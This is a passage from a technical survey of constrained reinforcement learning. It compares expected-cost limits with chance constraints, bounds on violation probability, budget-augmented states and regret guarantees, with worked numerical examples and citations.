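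Trained policies can come close to this extreme. Tetteh and Fleming used one method to train policies on a simulated navigation task with a cost budget of 25. Averaged over three training runs, the mean cost was 20, but the ten worst of each policy's 100 test episodes cost 204 on average. Ten episodes at 204 add up to 2,040, and 100 episodes at a mean of 20 add up to about the same, so practically all of the cost came from one episode in ten.

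When the threshold $b$ is at most the limit $\tau$, the bound is 1 or more and excludes nothing. A sharper inequality would not help. If $b$ is below $\tau$, a policy that always costs exactly $\tau$ meets the limit but exceeds $b$ in every trajectory. If $b$ equals $\tau$, a policy that costs $1.001\tau$ in 99.9 per cent of trajectories and nothing in the rest also meets the limit. The lack of a guarantee at $b = \tau$ is awkward, because a designer who sets an expected-cost limit of 1 probably has a threshold of 1 in mind.

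If a trajectory must have a cost below the limit to be safe, a policy can meet the limit on expected cost without producing any safe trajectories. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a trajectory safe only if it never leaves a given set of safe states. Suppose the cost counts the steps spent outside this set, and the limit is 1. A policy that spends exactly one step outside it in every trajectory meets the limit, although none of its trajectories is safe. Chen and colleagues therefore object that, under a CMDP, "even safety violations in all trajectories are acceptable" if their amount stays below the limit.

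By Markov's inequality, setting the limit on expected cost to $\tau = qb$ keeps the probability of exceeding the threshold $b$ at or below $q$. For $b = 5$ and $q = 0.05$, this limit is 0.25. Any algorithm with zero violation of this stricter limit also satisfies the chance constraint, with probability at least $1-\delta$. But the stricter limit may exclude harmless policies. If a route always costs 0.9 and the threshold is 1, no trajectory on it exceeds the threshold. Yet with $q = 0.05$, the limit is 0.05, and the learner can take this route in only one episode out of 18.

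McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for budgets that a policy must respect at every moment of every trajectory. Enforcing such a budget through a smaller budget for expected cost can produce a policy that earns arbitrarily less than the best policy that respects the original budget.

The expectation also averages over the situations in which episodes take place. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) sets a limit of 0.05 on the rate of violations across all contexts. Under that limit alone, a policy could violate the constraint in every mission of one type, if that type made up 5 per cent of missions and there were no violations in the others. The paper therefore also considers a separate limit of 0.05 for each scenario. Low violation rates in some scenarios then can't offset a high rate in another,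 but the limit within each scenario still applies to a mean.

For the same reason, a policy within its expected budget may still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The paper adds a filter that checks each proposed action before execution against a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and steps. Such a filter uses the costs of the current trajectory, which the expected-cost limit does not take into account.

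### What a variance bound would add

A policy whose cost varies little around its mean can't exceed a distant threshold often. Cantelli's inequality makes this precise. For a policy with mean cost $\mu < b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C \ge b) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (b-\mu)^2}.$$

The table compares the two inequalities for a policy with a mean cost of 1.

| Threshold $b$ | Mean only | Mean and $\sigma = 1$ | Mean and $\sigma = 0.5$ |
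|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the inequality into a constraint for training. If $\mu \le b$ and

$$\Bigl(\frac1q - 1\Bigr)\sigma^2 \;\le\; (b-\mu)^2,$$

then the exceedance probability is at most $q$. For $q = 0.05$, the distance from the mean to the threshold has to be at least 4.4 standard deviations. With a mean of 1 and a threshold of 5, a standard deviation of 0.91 is small enough. With a mean of 0.8 and a threshold of 1, it has to be below 0.046. A policy whose mean equals the threshold satisfies the condition only if its cost never varies, so knowing the variance does not remove the need for a margin.

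The regret and violation theorems for CMDPs bound only means, so they give no value for $\sigma$. The range of the cost gives a crude upper bound on $\sigma$, but using it does not improve on the bound from the mean alone. For example, a cost between 0 and 10 with a mean of 1 has a variance of at most 9. At $b = 5$, Cantelli's inequality then gives a bound of 0.36, compared with 0.2 from the mean.

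A variance limit also doesn't fit into the linear program for CMDPs. The square of the total cost is

$$C^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \bigl(c_h^2 + 2\,y_h c_h\bigr),$$

where $y_h$ is the cost accumulated before step $h$. The present state and action don't determine $y_h$, so Tangri and Calliess add the accumulated cost to the state. In the earlier example with ten steps, the variance is 9 if the costly steps all occur together and 0 if each trajectory has exactly one, although the average cost at each step is the same. Wachi and colleagues accordingly list limits on variance as a separate formulation from limits on expected cost, and mention finance as their main use.

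### The best policy exceeds the threshold too

Exceedances need not become rare as the learner approaches the best policy $\pi^*$, because $\pi^*$ only has to satisfy the limit on expected cost, and its cost may exceed the threshold in most episodes.

Suppose one route earns a reward of 1 and costs 1.1, another earns and costs nothing, and the limit on expected cost and the threshold for realised cost are both 1. The best policy under the limit takes the first route with probability $1/1.1 = 10/11$. Its expected cost is exactly 1, but its realised cost exceeds the threshold in about 91 per cent of episodes.

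A learner that played this policy from the first episode would have zero regret, zero signed violation and zero strong violation. In a million episodes, about 909,000 of its trajectories would exceed the threshold. Even a theorem that guaranteed zero regret and zero violation of both kinds would therefore not rule out this outcome.

Learning for longer doesn't keep trajectories under the threshold either. In this example, a learner's average distance from the probability $10/11$ is bounded by its regret and strong violation per episode. If total regret and strong violation both grow sublinearly, the distance shrinks to zero, and the share of trajectories over the threshold approaches 91 per cent. OptPess-LP, with the free route as its safe policy, would start with no exceedances and move towards 91 per cent as its cost estimates became more precise, and a better algorithm would get there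 sooner.

If a chance constraint of $q = 0.05$ replaces the expected-cost limit, the best policy takes the first route 5 per cent of the time and earns 0.05 per episode. Its regret against the CMDP benchmark is $10/11 - 0.05$, or about 0.86 per episode and 859,000 over a million episodes. Any learner that keeps its exceedance probability at or below 5 per cent in every episode has at least this much regret, so no such learner can achieve sublinear regret in this problem.

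An excess of 0.1 may be harmless, but larger excesses can also occur, though less often. If the first route costs 2, the best policy takes it half the time, and if it costs 10, a tenth of the time. In each case the policy incurs the higher cost as often as Markov's inequality allows. Maximising reward does not keep the learner away from that bound, because the learner does best by using the whole expected budget on whichever route gives the most reward per unit of cost.

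The chance-constrained optimum can be less cautious than the expected-cost optimum. If $q = 0.15$ and a route costs 10, the optimal policy may take that route in 15 per cent of episodes, and its expected cost of 1.5 then exceeds the limit of 1. This can happen because a chance constraint doesn't limit how far a trajectory goes over the threshold. McMahan and Zhu conclude that optimal policies under either kind of limit can exceed a strict budget for each trajectory by an arbitrary amount.

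### Realised cost over a whole run

Over many episodes, differences between realised and expected cost tend to cancel, so a bound on expected cost becomes more informative about the total. Let $C_k$ be the realised cost of episode $k$. The learner chooses $\pi_k$ before the episode starts, so, given everything that has happened up to then, the difference $C_k - J_c(\pi_k)$ has mean zero. It also varies within a range of width $H$. This is true even though each policy depends on the outcomes of earlier episodes. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies to sums of such differences and gives

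$$\Pr\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(C_k - J_c(\pi_k)\bigr) \ge t\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{KH^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta'$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta'$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_c(\pi_k) + H\sqrt{\frac{K \ln(1/\delta')}{2}}.$$

If an algorithm with zero violation runs for $K = 10{,}000$ episodes of 10 steps, with a limit of 1 per episode, its expected costs add up to at most 10,000. With $\delta' = 0.05$, the last term is about 1,224, so the realised total is at most about 11,224 with 95 per cent confidence. The zero-violation guarantee itself fails with probability at most $\delta$, so the probability that the realised total exceeds this bound is at most $\delta + 0.05$.

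This bound on the total cost also limits the number of costly trajectories. Each trajectory that costs more than $b = 5$ adds more than 5 to the total, so there can be at most 2,244 of them. By Markov's inequality, each episode's cost exceeds 5 with probability at most 0.2, and applying Azuma–Hoeffding to the count instead of the cost gives a slightly tighter bound of 2,122. Both bounds allow more than a fifth of the trajectories to cost over five times the limit. At $b = 1$ the guarantee gives no useful bound on the count, and the learner in the last example would have about 9,090 trajectories over the threshold.

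The random term grows as $\sqrt K$, the same rate as the better bounds on violation. A $\sqrt K$ bound on signed violation therefore implies a $\sqrt K$ bound on how far the total realised cost can exceed $\tau K$. In the example, the random term is about 12,200 for a million episodes, or 0.012 per episode, compared with 0.12 per episode for 10,000 episodes. The average realised cost thus settles at or below the limit, so the guarantee covers the costs actually incurred as well as the policies' expected costs.

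*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) also converts expected sums to realised ones, but its lemma allows a random deviation of order $\sqrt{KH}$ instead of $H\sqrt K$. This seems too small when costs within an episode are strongly correlated. Suppose a fair coin at the start of a 40-step episode decides whether every step costs 1 or every step costs 0. The total is 40 or 0, so it always differs from its mean by 20. For this single episode, the lemma would give a difference of at most 18.7 with 95 per cent confidence. Correcting this probably wouldn't change the order of the paper's main bound, because estimation errors contribute a larger term of order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}$.

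The cancellation that makes the total predictable also hides the individual excesses. In the realised total, a trajectory that costs nothing offsets one that costs 2, just as a safe policy offsets an unsafe one in signed violation. If one adds up only the positive excesses,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\; C_k - \tau\},$$

nothing cancels, and the sum can grow linearly even with zero strong violation. Policy 2, with its cost of 10 in one trajectory out of ten, adds 0.9 per episode on average. Over 10,000 episodes the sum is about 9,000, and by the same inequality it is at least 7,890 or so with 95 per cent probability.

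Among all costs between 0 and $H$ with mean at most $\tau \le H/2$, the largest possible mean excess over $\tau$ is $\tau(1 - \tau/H)$, which is 0.9 here. Policy 2 reaches this maximum because its cost is always either 0 or $H$. Zero violation guarantees that the realised excess is no larger than this on average, but further learning does not make the cumulative excess sublinear. In the original two-route problem, with costs of 10 and 0, Policy 2 is also the best policy under the expected-cost limit, so the realised excess of every algorithm with sublinear regret and strong violation grows as $0.9K$.

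### A budget for the whole run

Some learners have a strict budget for the total cost of all episodes. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) formulates this problem without states, for a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards and costs. Each resource has a fixed budget. The process stops as soon as the realised total cost for any resource exceeds its budget, and only rewards from earlier rounds count.

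Brantley and colleagues extend this to episodic learning with states. The learner has a budget $B$ for its total realised cost over $K$ episodes, and it can sit out an episode, earning and costing nothing. Their algorithm plans optimistically, like OptCMDP-bonus, but with a lower limit of

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)B}{K}$$

on the expected cost of each episode. The reserve $\epsilon B$ has to cover both the errors in the learner's estimates and the randomness of the realised costs. Call the bound on these together $G$. With high probability, the realised total is at most $(1-\epsilon)B + G$, which is within the budget if $\epsilon = G/B$.

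If the learner already knows the environment, $G$ consists only of the random term. With a total budget of 10,000 for 10,000 episodes, $G$ is 1,224. The learner stays within the total budget with 95 per cent probability if it holds back that amount, about 12 per cent of the budget, and plans for an expected cost of 0.878 per episode.

The reserve reduces reward by at most $\epsilon H$ per episode, because the learner could always follow the best policy with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise do nothing. Adding the estimation errors gives a bound of $2HG/B$ on average regret per episode. Since $G$ is of order $\sqrt K$, this bound goes to zero as long as the budget grows faster than $\sqrt K$. Brantley and colleagues compare this requirement with that of an earlier method for a single long episode, which needs a budget of order $K^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, ignoring other factors,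 $\sqrt K$ is 1,000 and $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

The other factors are large, however. In the example with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the leading part of $G$ is about $12{,}600\sqrt K$, even without constants and logarithms. With a budget of one unit per episode, the total budget exceeds this only after about 160 million episodes, and the theorem does not apply before then.

Although the expected-cost optimum is a misleading benchmark for single trajectories, it is a sensible one for Brantley and colleagues, who limit the total realised cost over all $K$ episodes to a budget $B$. They compare it with the best strategy that may adapt to the whole history and never exceeds the budget. Averaging how often that strategy visits each state and action at each step, over all episodes, gives an ordinary policy with the same average reward and an expected cost of at most $B/K$. The strategy therefore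 earns no more per episode than the best policy under an expected-cost limit of $B/K$.

This works because the reserve is a small share of a large budget. With a single episode, the budget covers only one trajectory, so there are no other costs to average with. The random term is $10\sqrt{\ln(20)/2}$, or about 12.2, which is more than the highest cost any trajectory can have, so the argument gives no guarantee.

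It also requires an environment that does not change. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) explains that, when an adversary chooses rewards and costs, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against the best fixed mix of actions within the budget. A learner can guarantee at most a constant fraction of that mix's reward. The paper avoids this limit by comparing the learner only with strategies that spend their budget at a steady pace.

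A budget for the whole run does not restrict individual episodes. In the original two-route problem, a learner with a budget of 10,000 can take the fast route exactly 1,000 times and is certain never to exceed its budget. Each of those 1,000 trajectories still costs 10. McMahan and Zhu add that the final policy need not satisfy any constraint.

The paper also discusses a variant that sets a budget for each episode and ends the episode when the learner exceeds it. The learner keeps the reward it earned before that point, which gives it an incentive to choose unsafe actions. Whether ending the episode is enough depends on what the cost measures. A vehicle that runs out of fuel stops by itself, but ending an episode after a collision does not undo the collision.

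### Costs that can be averaged

For some costs, the mean is the right quantity to limit. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a month, and each job uses between 0 and 10 units of electricity. The operator pays for the total, so it makes no difference whether every job uses 1 unit or every tenth job uses 10 and the rest use none. An expected-cost limit of 1 unit per job keeps the monthly total below about 11,224 units with 95 per cent confidence.

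A chance constraint would control the monthly total less well here, because it limits how often jobs exceed the threshold but not by how much. With a threshold of 1 unit and $q = 0.05$, it permits a policy that uses 10 units in 5 per cent of jobs and 1 unit in the rest. That policy averages 1.45 units per job, or about 14,500 units a month.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) defends limits on cumulative cost on the grounds that safety often concerns a whole trajectory rather than single states and actions. It cites applications in robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance. In its system maintenance example, a system can tolerate a certain expected number of visits to a hazardous region. Limiting the expected number is reasonable if each visit causes similar wear and the operator repairs it as it accumulates, but it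 would be a poor model if the third visit in a row destroyed the machine.

Expected cost is also much easier to work with. Wachi and colleagues say it is popular because it has the same structure as expected reward, which the primal-dual algorithms depend on. This is a good reason to develop the theory for expected cost first, but it has no bearing on whether a given harm can be averaged.

Brantley and colleagues consider it acceptable for a car to run out of fuel if this happens rarely, and even less serious for an advertiser to exhaust its budget in some month. McMahan and Zhu object that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". Each position makes sense for a different kind of cost. A fleet owner's fuel bill is a sum over many trips, so cheap trips make up for expensive ones, but fuel left in one car's tank can't help another car that has run out.

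Averaging is therefore appropriate when the same party bears the cost of many episodes and the harm is roughly proportional to the total. Medical treatment usually fails the first condition, since a good outcome for one patient does not compensate another for a bad one. A bank with small reserves may fail the second, because a single loss of 10 can ruin it even if ten losses of 1 spread over a year would not. Brantley and colleagues similarly call for careful review before anyone applies such algorithms to drugs for severe diseases or to self-driving cars, and suggest that the learner may need data collected in advance, even if collecting it is costly.

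A CMDP can sometimes still be used for harms of this second kind, because the designer chooses what counts as a cost. If a trajectory has cost 1 when it goes wrong and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is the probability that it goes wrong.

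## When is an expected cost a violation probability?

A CMDP assigns costs to individual steps, so a cost of 1 for a trajectory that goes wrong has to be assigned to a particular step. If going wrong means entering a set of unsafe states, the cost can be 1 on the first entry and 0 at every other step. The expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ is then the probability of entering the set, so an expected-cost limit of $\tau = q$ is equivalent to a chance constraint at level $q$.

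If entering the unsafe set ends the episode, as a crash might, nothing else has to change. Otherwise the cost depends on whether the trajectory has been unsafe before, which the current state may not record. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) adds a binary flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good when the trajectory leaves the safe set, so its mean at the end of the episode is the probability that the whole trajectory was safe. The visited states fully determine the flag. Adding it at most doubles the number of states, and the probabilities of moving between the original states do not change.

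With the flag in the state, the usual tools for expected costs apply. For known dynamics, Schmid and colleagues show that an optimal policy can simply choose at random between two deterministic policies at the start of each episode. Their first method searches for the multiplier by bisection and reaches the optimum only in the limit. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with two linear programs, which give an exact solution when states and actions are finite. A flag with three values also covers tasks where the trajectory must reach a target before leaving the safe set.

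The learning theorems also apply. Let $p_k$ be the probability that policy $\pi_k$ enters the unsafe set. Strong violation is then the sum of $\max\{0, p_k - q\}$, and zero violation means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $p_k$ is at most $q$. However, the Slater gap $\gamma$ is at most $q$, because no policy's entry probability can be negative. If a regret bound has a factor of $1/\gamma$, that factor is at least 20 when $q = 0.05$.

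The best policy under such a constraint may also behave oddly. Once the flag has dropped, caution can no longer improve the probability of safety, so the policy maximises reward as if there were no constraint. Before that, it takes its permitted risk of failure where staying safe would lose the most reward. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications, since they may favour actions that are likely to be unsafe when every safe action would lose a lot of reward.

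### Counting every unsafe step

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, do without the flag and count every unsafe step. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a trajectory. They require the expected fraction of safe steps to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[1 - \frac{N}{H}\right] \ge 1 - \frac{q}{H}.$$

(They number the steps from 0 to $T$, so their $T+1$ is $H$ here.) Multiplying by $H$ and rearranging turns this into $\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] \le q$, an ordinary expected-cost limit with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. The proof that it implies the chance constraint takes one line:

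$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_h \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[N] \;\le\; q.$$

The first inequality is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For ten steps and $q = 0.05$, the expected fraction of safe steps has to be at least 99.5 per cent. Paternain and colleagues contrast their definition of safety with an earlier one that applies to each step separately. If each of the ten steps is unsafe with probability 0.05, and no trajectory has more than one unsafe step, half of the trajectories contain an unsafe step.

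The surrogate's cost depends only on the current state, so standard algorithms can handle it. A designer could also add a bonus to the reward for each safe step, but Paternain and colleagues point out that the size of the bonus has no simple relation to the resulting probability. If the bonus is too large, the policy may stay safe by never attempting the task. A primal-dual algorithm adjusts the size of the bonus automatically.

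The converse fails because one bad trajectory can contain many unsafe steps. Suppose a policy is unsafe in 5 per cent of its trajectories and, in those, stays unsafe for all ten steps. It satisfies the chance constraint at $q = 0.05$, but $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is 0.5, ten times the surrogate's limit. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(N \ge 1)\cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

If unsafe trajectories have $m$ unsafe steps on average, the surrogate allows at most a fraction $q/m$ of all trajectories to be unsafe. The surrogate is exact when $m = 1$, and counting only the first unsafe step in each trajectory ensures this. Schmid and colleagues note that approximations based on the union bound are especially conservative over long horizons, where $m$ can be large.

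The surrogate may rule out every policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that a solution exists if some policy is unsafe in at most a share $q/H$ of its trajectories, or 0.5 per cent in the example. Suppose instead that the safest policy is unsafe in 1 per cent of its trajectories, and at every step of those. Its $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is 0.1, which exceeds the surrogate's limit of 0.05, even though its share of unsafe trajectories is a fifth of what the chance constraint allows.

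### How much reward the surrogate gives up

Chen and colleagues bound the loss by placing the chance constraint between two expected-cost limits. A policy that satisfies the chance constraint is unsafe in at most a share $q$ of its trajectories, for at most $H$ steps each, so its $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is at most $qH$. Let $R(x)$ be the highest expected reward of any policy with $\mathbb{E}[N] \le x$, and let $R_{\text{chance}}$ be the highest under the chance constraint. Then

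$$R(q) \;\le\; R_{\text{chance}} \;\le\; R(qH).$$

Raising the limit from $q$ to $qH$ can't increase reward by more than the multiplier at $q$ times the change in the limit, because each further unsafe step is worth no more than the last. If $\lambda_q$ is the reward per expected unsafe step at the limit $q$, the surrogate loses at most

$$R_{\text{chance}} - R(q) \;\le\; \lambda_q\, q\,(H-1).$$

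Chen and colleagues express the multiplier per unit of the safe fraction, which makes it $H$ times as large, so their bound has $(H-1)/H$ instead of $H-1$.

The two-route example attains this bound if every step on the fast route counts as unsafe. The fast route earns 10 over ten unsafe steps, so $\lambda_q = 1$. For $q = 0.05$, the surrogate allows the fast route with probability 0.005, for an expected reward of 0.05. The chance constraint allows it with probability 0.05, for an expected reward of 0.5. The difference of 0.45 equals the bound, $1 \times 0.05 \times 9$.

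As Chen and colleagues caution, the multiplier in the formula also depends on $q$ and can rise as the limit becomes stricter, so the loss may not shrink in proportion to $q$. The general estimate from the section on primal-dual algorithms, $\lambda \le H/\gamma$, is too loose to help. Since $\gamma$ is at most $q$ here, the estimate can't bring the bound on the loss below $H(H-1) = 90$, in a problem where no policy earns more than 10. The bound is informative only when the multiplier is moderate, which is the case when safe behaviour gives up little reward.

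### A correction for discounting

Many practical algorithms discount, multiplying the reward and cost of step $h$ by $g^{h-1}$ for some factor $g$ slightly below 1. (Papers usually call this factor $\gamma$.) A late unsafe step then counts for less than an early one, and the union-bound argument no longer gives exactly $q$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out the correction. If a policy satisfies the discounted version of the surrogate,

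$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} g^{h-1} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_h \text{ is unsafe}) \le \frac{q}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} g^{h-1}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(N \ge 1) \le \kappa q, \quad \kappa = \frac1H\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} g^{-k}.$$

A policy that is unsafe only at the last step can reach this probability. For ten steps and $g = 0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 1.05, so a nominal limit of 5 per cent allows a violation probability of up to 5.2 per cent. The correction grows quickly with the horizon. Mestres and colleagues train humanoid robots that act 50 times a second for ten seconds, or 500 steps. With the same illustrative discount factor, $\kappa$ would be about 30, and the bound for $q = 0.05$ would exceed 1 and so guarantee nothing. Dividing the permitted level by $\kappa$ restores the guarantee but makes the limit 30 times as strict.

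For a task with no end, Paternain and colleagues guarantee safety only up to a time $t_0$ that the designer chooses. The discounted expected number of unsafe steps must be at most $g^{t_0} q$. With $g = 0.99$, $t_0 = 500$ and $q = 0.05$, this limit is about 0.0003.

Using the exact indicator of a safe trajectory would avoid these losses, but Mestres and colleagues found that it tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. They instead trained with a smoothed, discounted version of the surrogate, which also rewards the robot for keeping away from the boundary of the safe set.

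### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

A threshold on total cost works like an unsafe set, except that the original state doesn't show how close the trajectory is to it. The learner can therefore plan with the budget-augmented state $(s_h, y_h)$, where $y_h$ is again the cost accumulated before step $h$. The new cost is 1 at the step where the total first passes $b$:

$$\tilde c_h\bigl((s,y),a\bigr) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \le b < y + c_h(s,a), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

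Since costs are never negative, the total can pass $b$ only once. The sum of the new costs is therefore 1 if $C > b$ and 0 otherwise, and its mean is the probability that $C > b$. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, states this reduction with the cost of 1 at the last step instead of when the total passes $b$.

The reduction also restores the linear program. If $x_h(s,y,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ with accumulated cost $y$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$, the chance constraint is

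$$\sum_{h,s,y,a} x_h(s,y,a)\,\tilde c_h\bigl((s,y),a\bigr) \le q.$$

The state now includes the joint distribution of costs across steps, which the original program could not represent. But with arbitrary step costs, the number of values that $y$ can take can grow exponentially with the horizon, and the exact problem is NP-hard in general.

### What the learning theorems then guarantee

McMahan states the reduction but no regret bound, and Efroni and colleagues prove a regret bound but not for this cost. Combining them is a derivation that neither paper makes, though a short one. Suppose the accumulated cost has $M$ possible levels, including one for every total above $b$. Applying the OptCMDP theorem to the $SM$ augmented states, with the missing factor $A$ restored, gives

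$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl\{0,\; \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_k}(C > b) - q\bigr\} \;\le\; \tilde O\Bigl(\sqrt{SM\,\mathcal N A H^4 K}\Bigr)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, apart from a term that does not grow with $K$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ bounds the number of episodes in which the exceedance probability was above $q + \varepsilon$. The regret bound has the same order, but the benchmark has changed. It is now the best policy under the chance constraint, so a learner can respect that constraint and still have sublinear regret, which was impossible against the optimum for expected cost.

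The same substitution works for OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues that starts from a known safe policy. The designer has to supply a policy $\pi^0$ whose exceedance probability $p^0$ is known and strictly below $q$. In return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner plays satisfies

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_k}(C > b) \le q.$$

This guarantee contains both $\delta$ and $q$, so it limits the probability that the next trajectory exceeds the threshold $b$. It also limits how many trajectories exceed it. When $q = 0.05$, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality from the previous section gives at most about 51,200 such trajectories in a million, with a further 5 per cent chance of error. The corresponding guarantee for expected cost was compatible with 909,000.

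The gap $q - p^0$, which replaces $\tau - c^0$, is at most 0.05 here, even if $\pi^0$ never exceeds the threshold. Compared with a gap of 1, this makes the regret bound at least 20 times larger and the initial phase, in which the learner plays only $\pi^0$, at least 400 times longer.

### The size of the enlarged problem

Suppose $b = 5$ and all step costs are known multiples of 0.1. The accumulated cost then has 51 levels from 0 to 5, plus one failure level for everything above 5, so $M = 52$. The usual example with 20 states then has $20 \times 52 = 1{,}040$ augmented states.

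The size of this increase in the bound depends on which form of the OptCMDP theorem one uses. The accumulated cost moves by a fixed rule, so the number of possible next states for each state and action stays the same. If that number is three, the leading term grows by a factor of $\sqrt{52}$, about 7. If one replaces $\mathcal N$ by the number of states, it grows by a factor of 52. In the form that Liu and colleagues list, with $S^3$ under the root, it grows by a factor of $52^{3/2}$, about 375. An exceedance probability can be above $q = 0.05$ by at most 0.95, so the trivial bound to beat is now $0.95K$. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

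| Treatment of the 52 levels | Leading term | Episodes before it beats $0.95K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, $S^3$ form | $H^2\sqrt{(52S)^3AK}$ | about 50 trillion |
| Separate estimates, $S^2$ form | $H^2\sqrt{(52S)^2AK}$ | about 48 billion |
| Separate estimates, 3 next states | $H^2\sqrt{3 \cdot 52\,SAK}$ | about 138 million |
| Shared estimates, 3 next states | $H^2\sqrt{3SAK}$ | about 2.7 million |
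| Shared estimates, future cost at most 1 | $H\sqrt{3SAK}$ | about 27,000 |

The first three rows are needlessly pessimistic because they come from a learner that treats the same state with accumulated costs of 1.3 and 1.4 as two unrelated states, and estimates the next-state probabilities separately for each. These probabilities don't depend on the accumulated cost. Lu and Yi use this in their method for discounted problems, where the learner can request samples from any state and action. They build one confidence set for each original state and action and reuse it at every step and budget level.

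The idea can also be applied to OptCMDP, again as a derivation. The learner counts visits to each original state, action and step, regardless of accumulated cost, and the extended linear program uses the resulting intervals at all 52 levels. The program may assign different optimistic transition probabilities to the same state at different levels, although the true probabilities don't depend on the level. This only enlarges the set of allowed models, which still contains the true one, so the best permitted policy remains available to the learner. In the counting argument, the $KH$ visits are divided among $SAH$ combinations instead of $52\,SAH$, so the factor of 52 disappears from the leading term.

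The last row of the table also uses the fact that the new cost adds up to at most 1 per episode. The original proof allows for a cost of up to $H$ in the rest of the episode, so replacing that limit with 1 removes one factor of $H$ from the violation bound. The regret bound keeps this factor because rewards can still add up to $H$.

For OptPess-LP, the two changes greatly shorten the time before the learner tries anything other than $\pi^0$. In the most favourable case, $\pi^0$ never exceeds the threshold and follows the same path every time. Even then, with separate estimates and the original widths, the learner would play $\pi^0$ for about $10^{15}$ episodes first. With shared estimates and a future cost of at most 1, the wait falls to about 2.5 billion episodes. Most of the remaining wait is due to the small gap.

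Sharing reduces the data the learner needs, but not the computation. OptCMDP's program still needs a separate set of unknowns at each level, 832,000 in total instead of 16,000. Each further threshold multiplies the number of levels, so two costs with 52 levels each give 2,704 combinations. If the step costs are random, the learner must also estimate their distribution, and each next state may come with up to 11 different costs. Lu and Yi avoid this by assuming the costs are known.

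### Rounding, and a policy that sees its budget

Costs that are not multiples of 0.1 have to be rounded. Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and every cost up. Any trajectory whose true cost exceeds the threshold then also exceeds it after rounding, so a policy that is safe in the rounded problem is safe in the original. With ten steps, rounding up adds less than 1 to the total, so every trajectory with a true cost of at most 4 still passes, but some that cost between 4 and 5 fail. If five steps cost 0.51 and five cost 0.41, the true total is 4.6, but the rounded total is 5.5. Lu and Yi point out that a policy whose cost often ends just below the threshold can fail the rounded test for this reason, even when the transitions are known. Using levels of 0.01 reduces the error to less than 0.1 but requires 502 levels. If costs were instead rounded down to multiples of 0.1, the learner could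 overlook trajectories that cost almost 6.

The policies in all these guarantees choose actions based on the accumulated cost as well as the state. Lu and Yi prove that, for such a policy, the state, the remaining budget and the step together determine the probability of failure in the rounded problem. A policy without access to the remaining budget may have to give up most of the reward. Suppose the first five steps cost 0 or 4 in total, with equal probability, and the learner can then take a job with reward 1 and cost 3. The threshold is still 5, so taking the job exceeds it only if the first five steps cost 4, which brings the total to 7. For $q = 0.05$, a policy that uses the budget can take the job every time the first five steps cost 0 and one time in ten when they cost 4, which earns 0.55 per episode on average. A policy that can't distinguish the two cases can take the job only one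 time in ten overall, and earns 0.1 on average.

The failure level has the same side effect as the safety flag. Once the total cost passes the threshold, there is no benefit to limiting further cost, so a policy that observes the failure level may incur as much as the episode allows. If the size of the excess matters, the designer can keep the original expected-cost limit as a second constraint. Expected cost is still linear in the augmented occupancy measure, and OptCMDP accepts several constraints, so the learner can plan for both limits in one program.

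## How hard is it to learn under a limit on violation probability?

The budget-augmented state turns a chance constraint into a linear one, but the number of cost levels can be very large. Planning can therefore be intractable even for a learner that knows every transition probability. The amount of data needed for learning can stay moderate even when exact planning is intractable.

### Why the constraint is not linear

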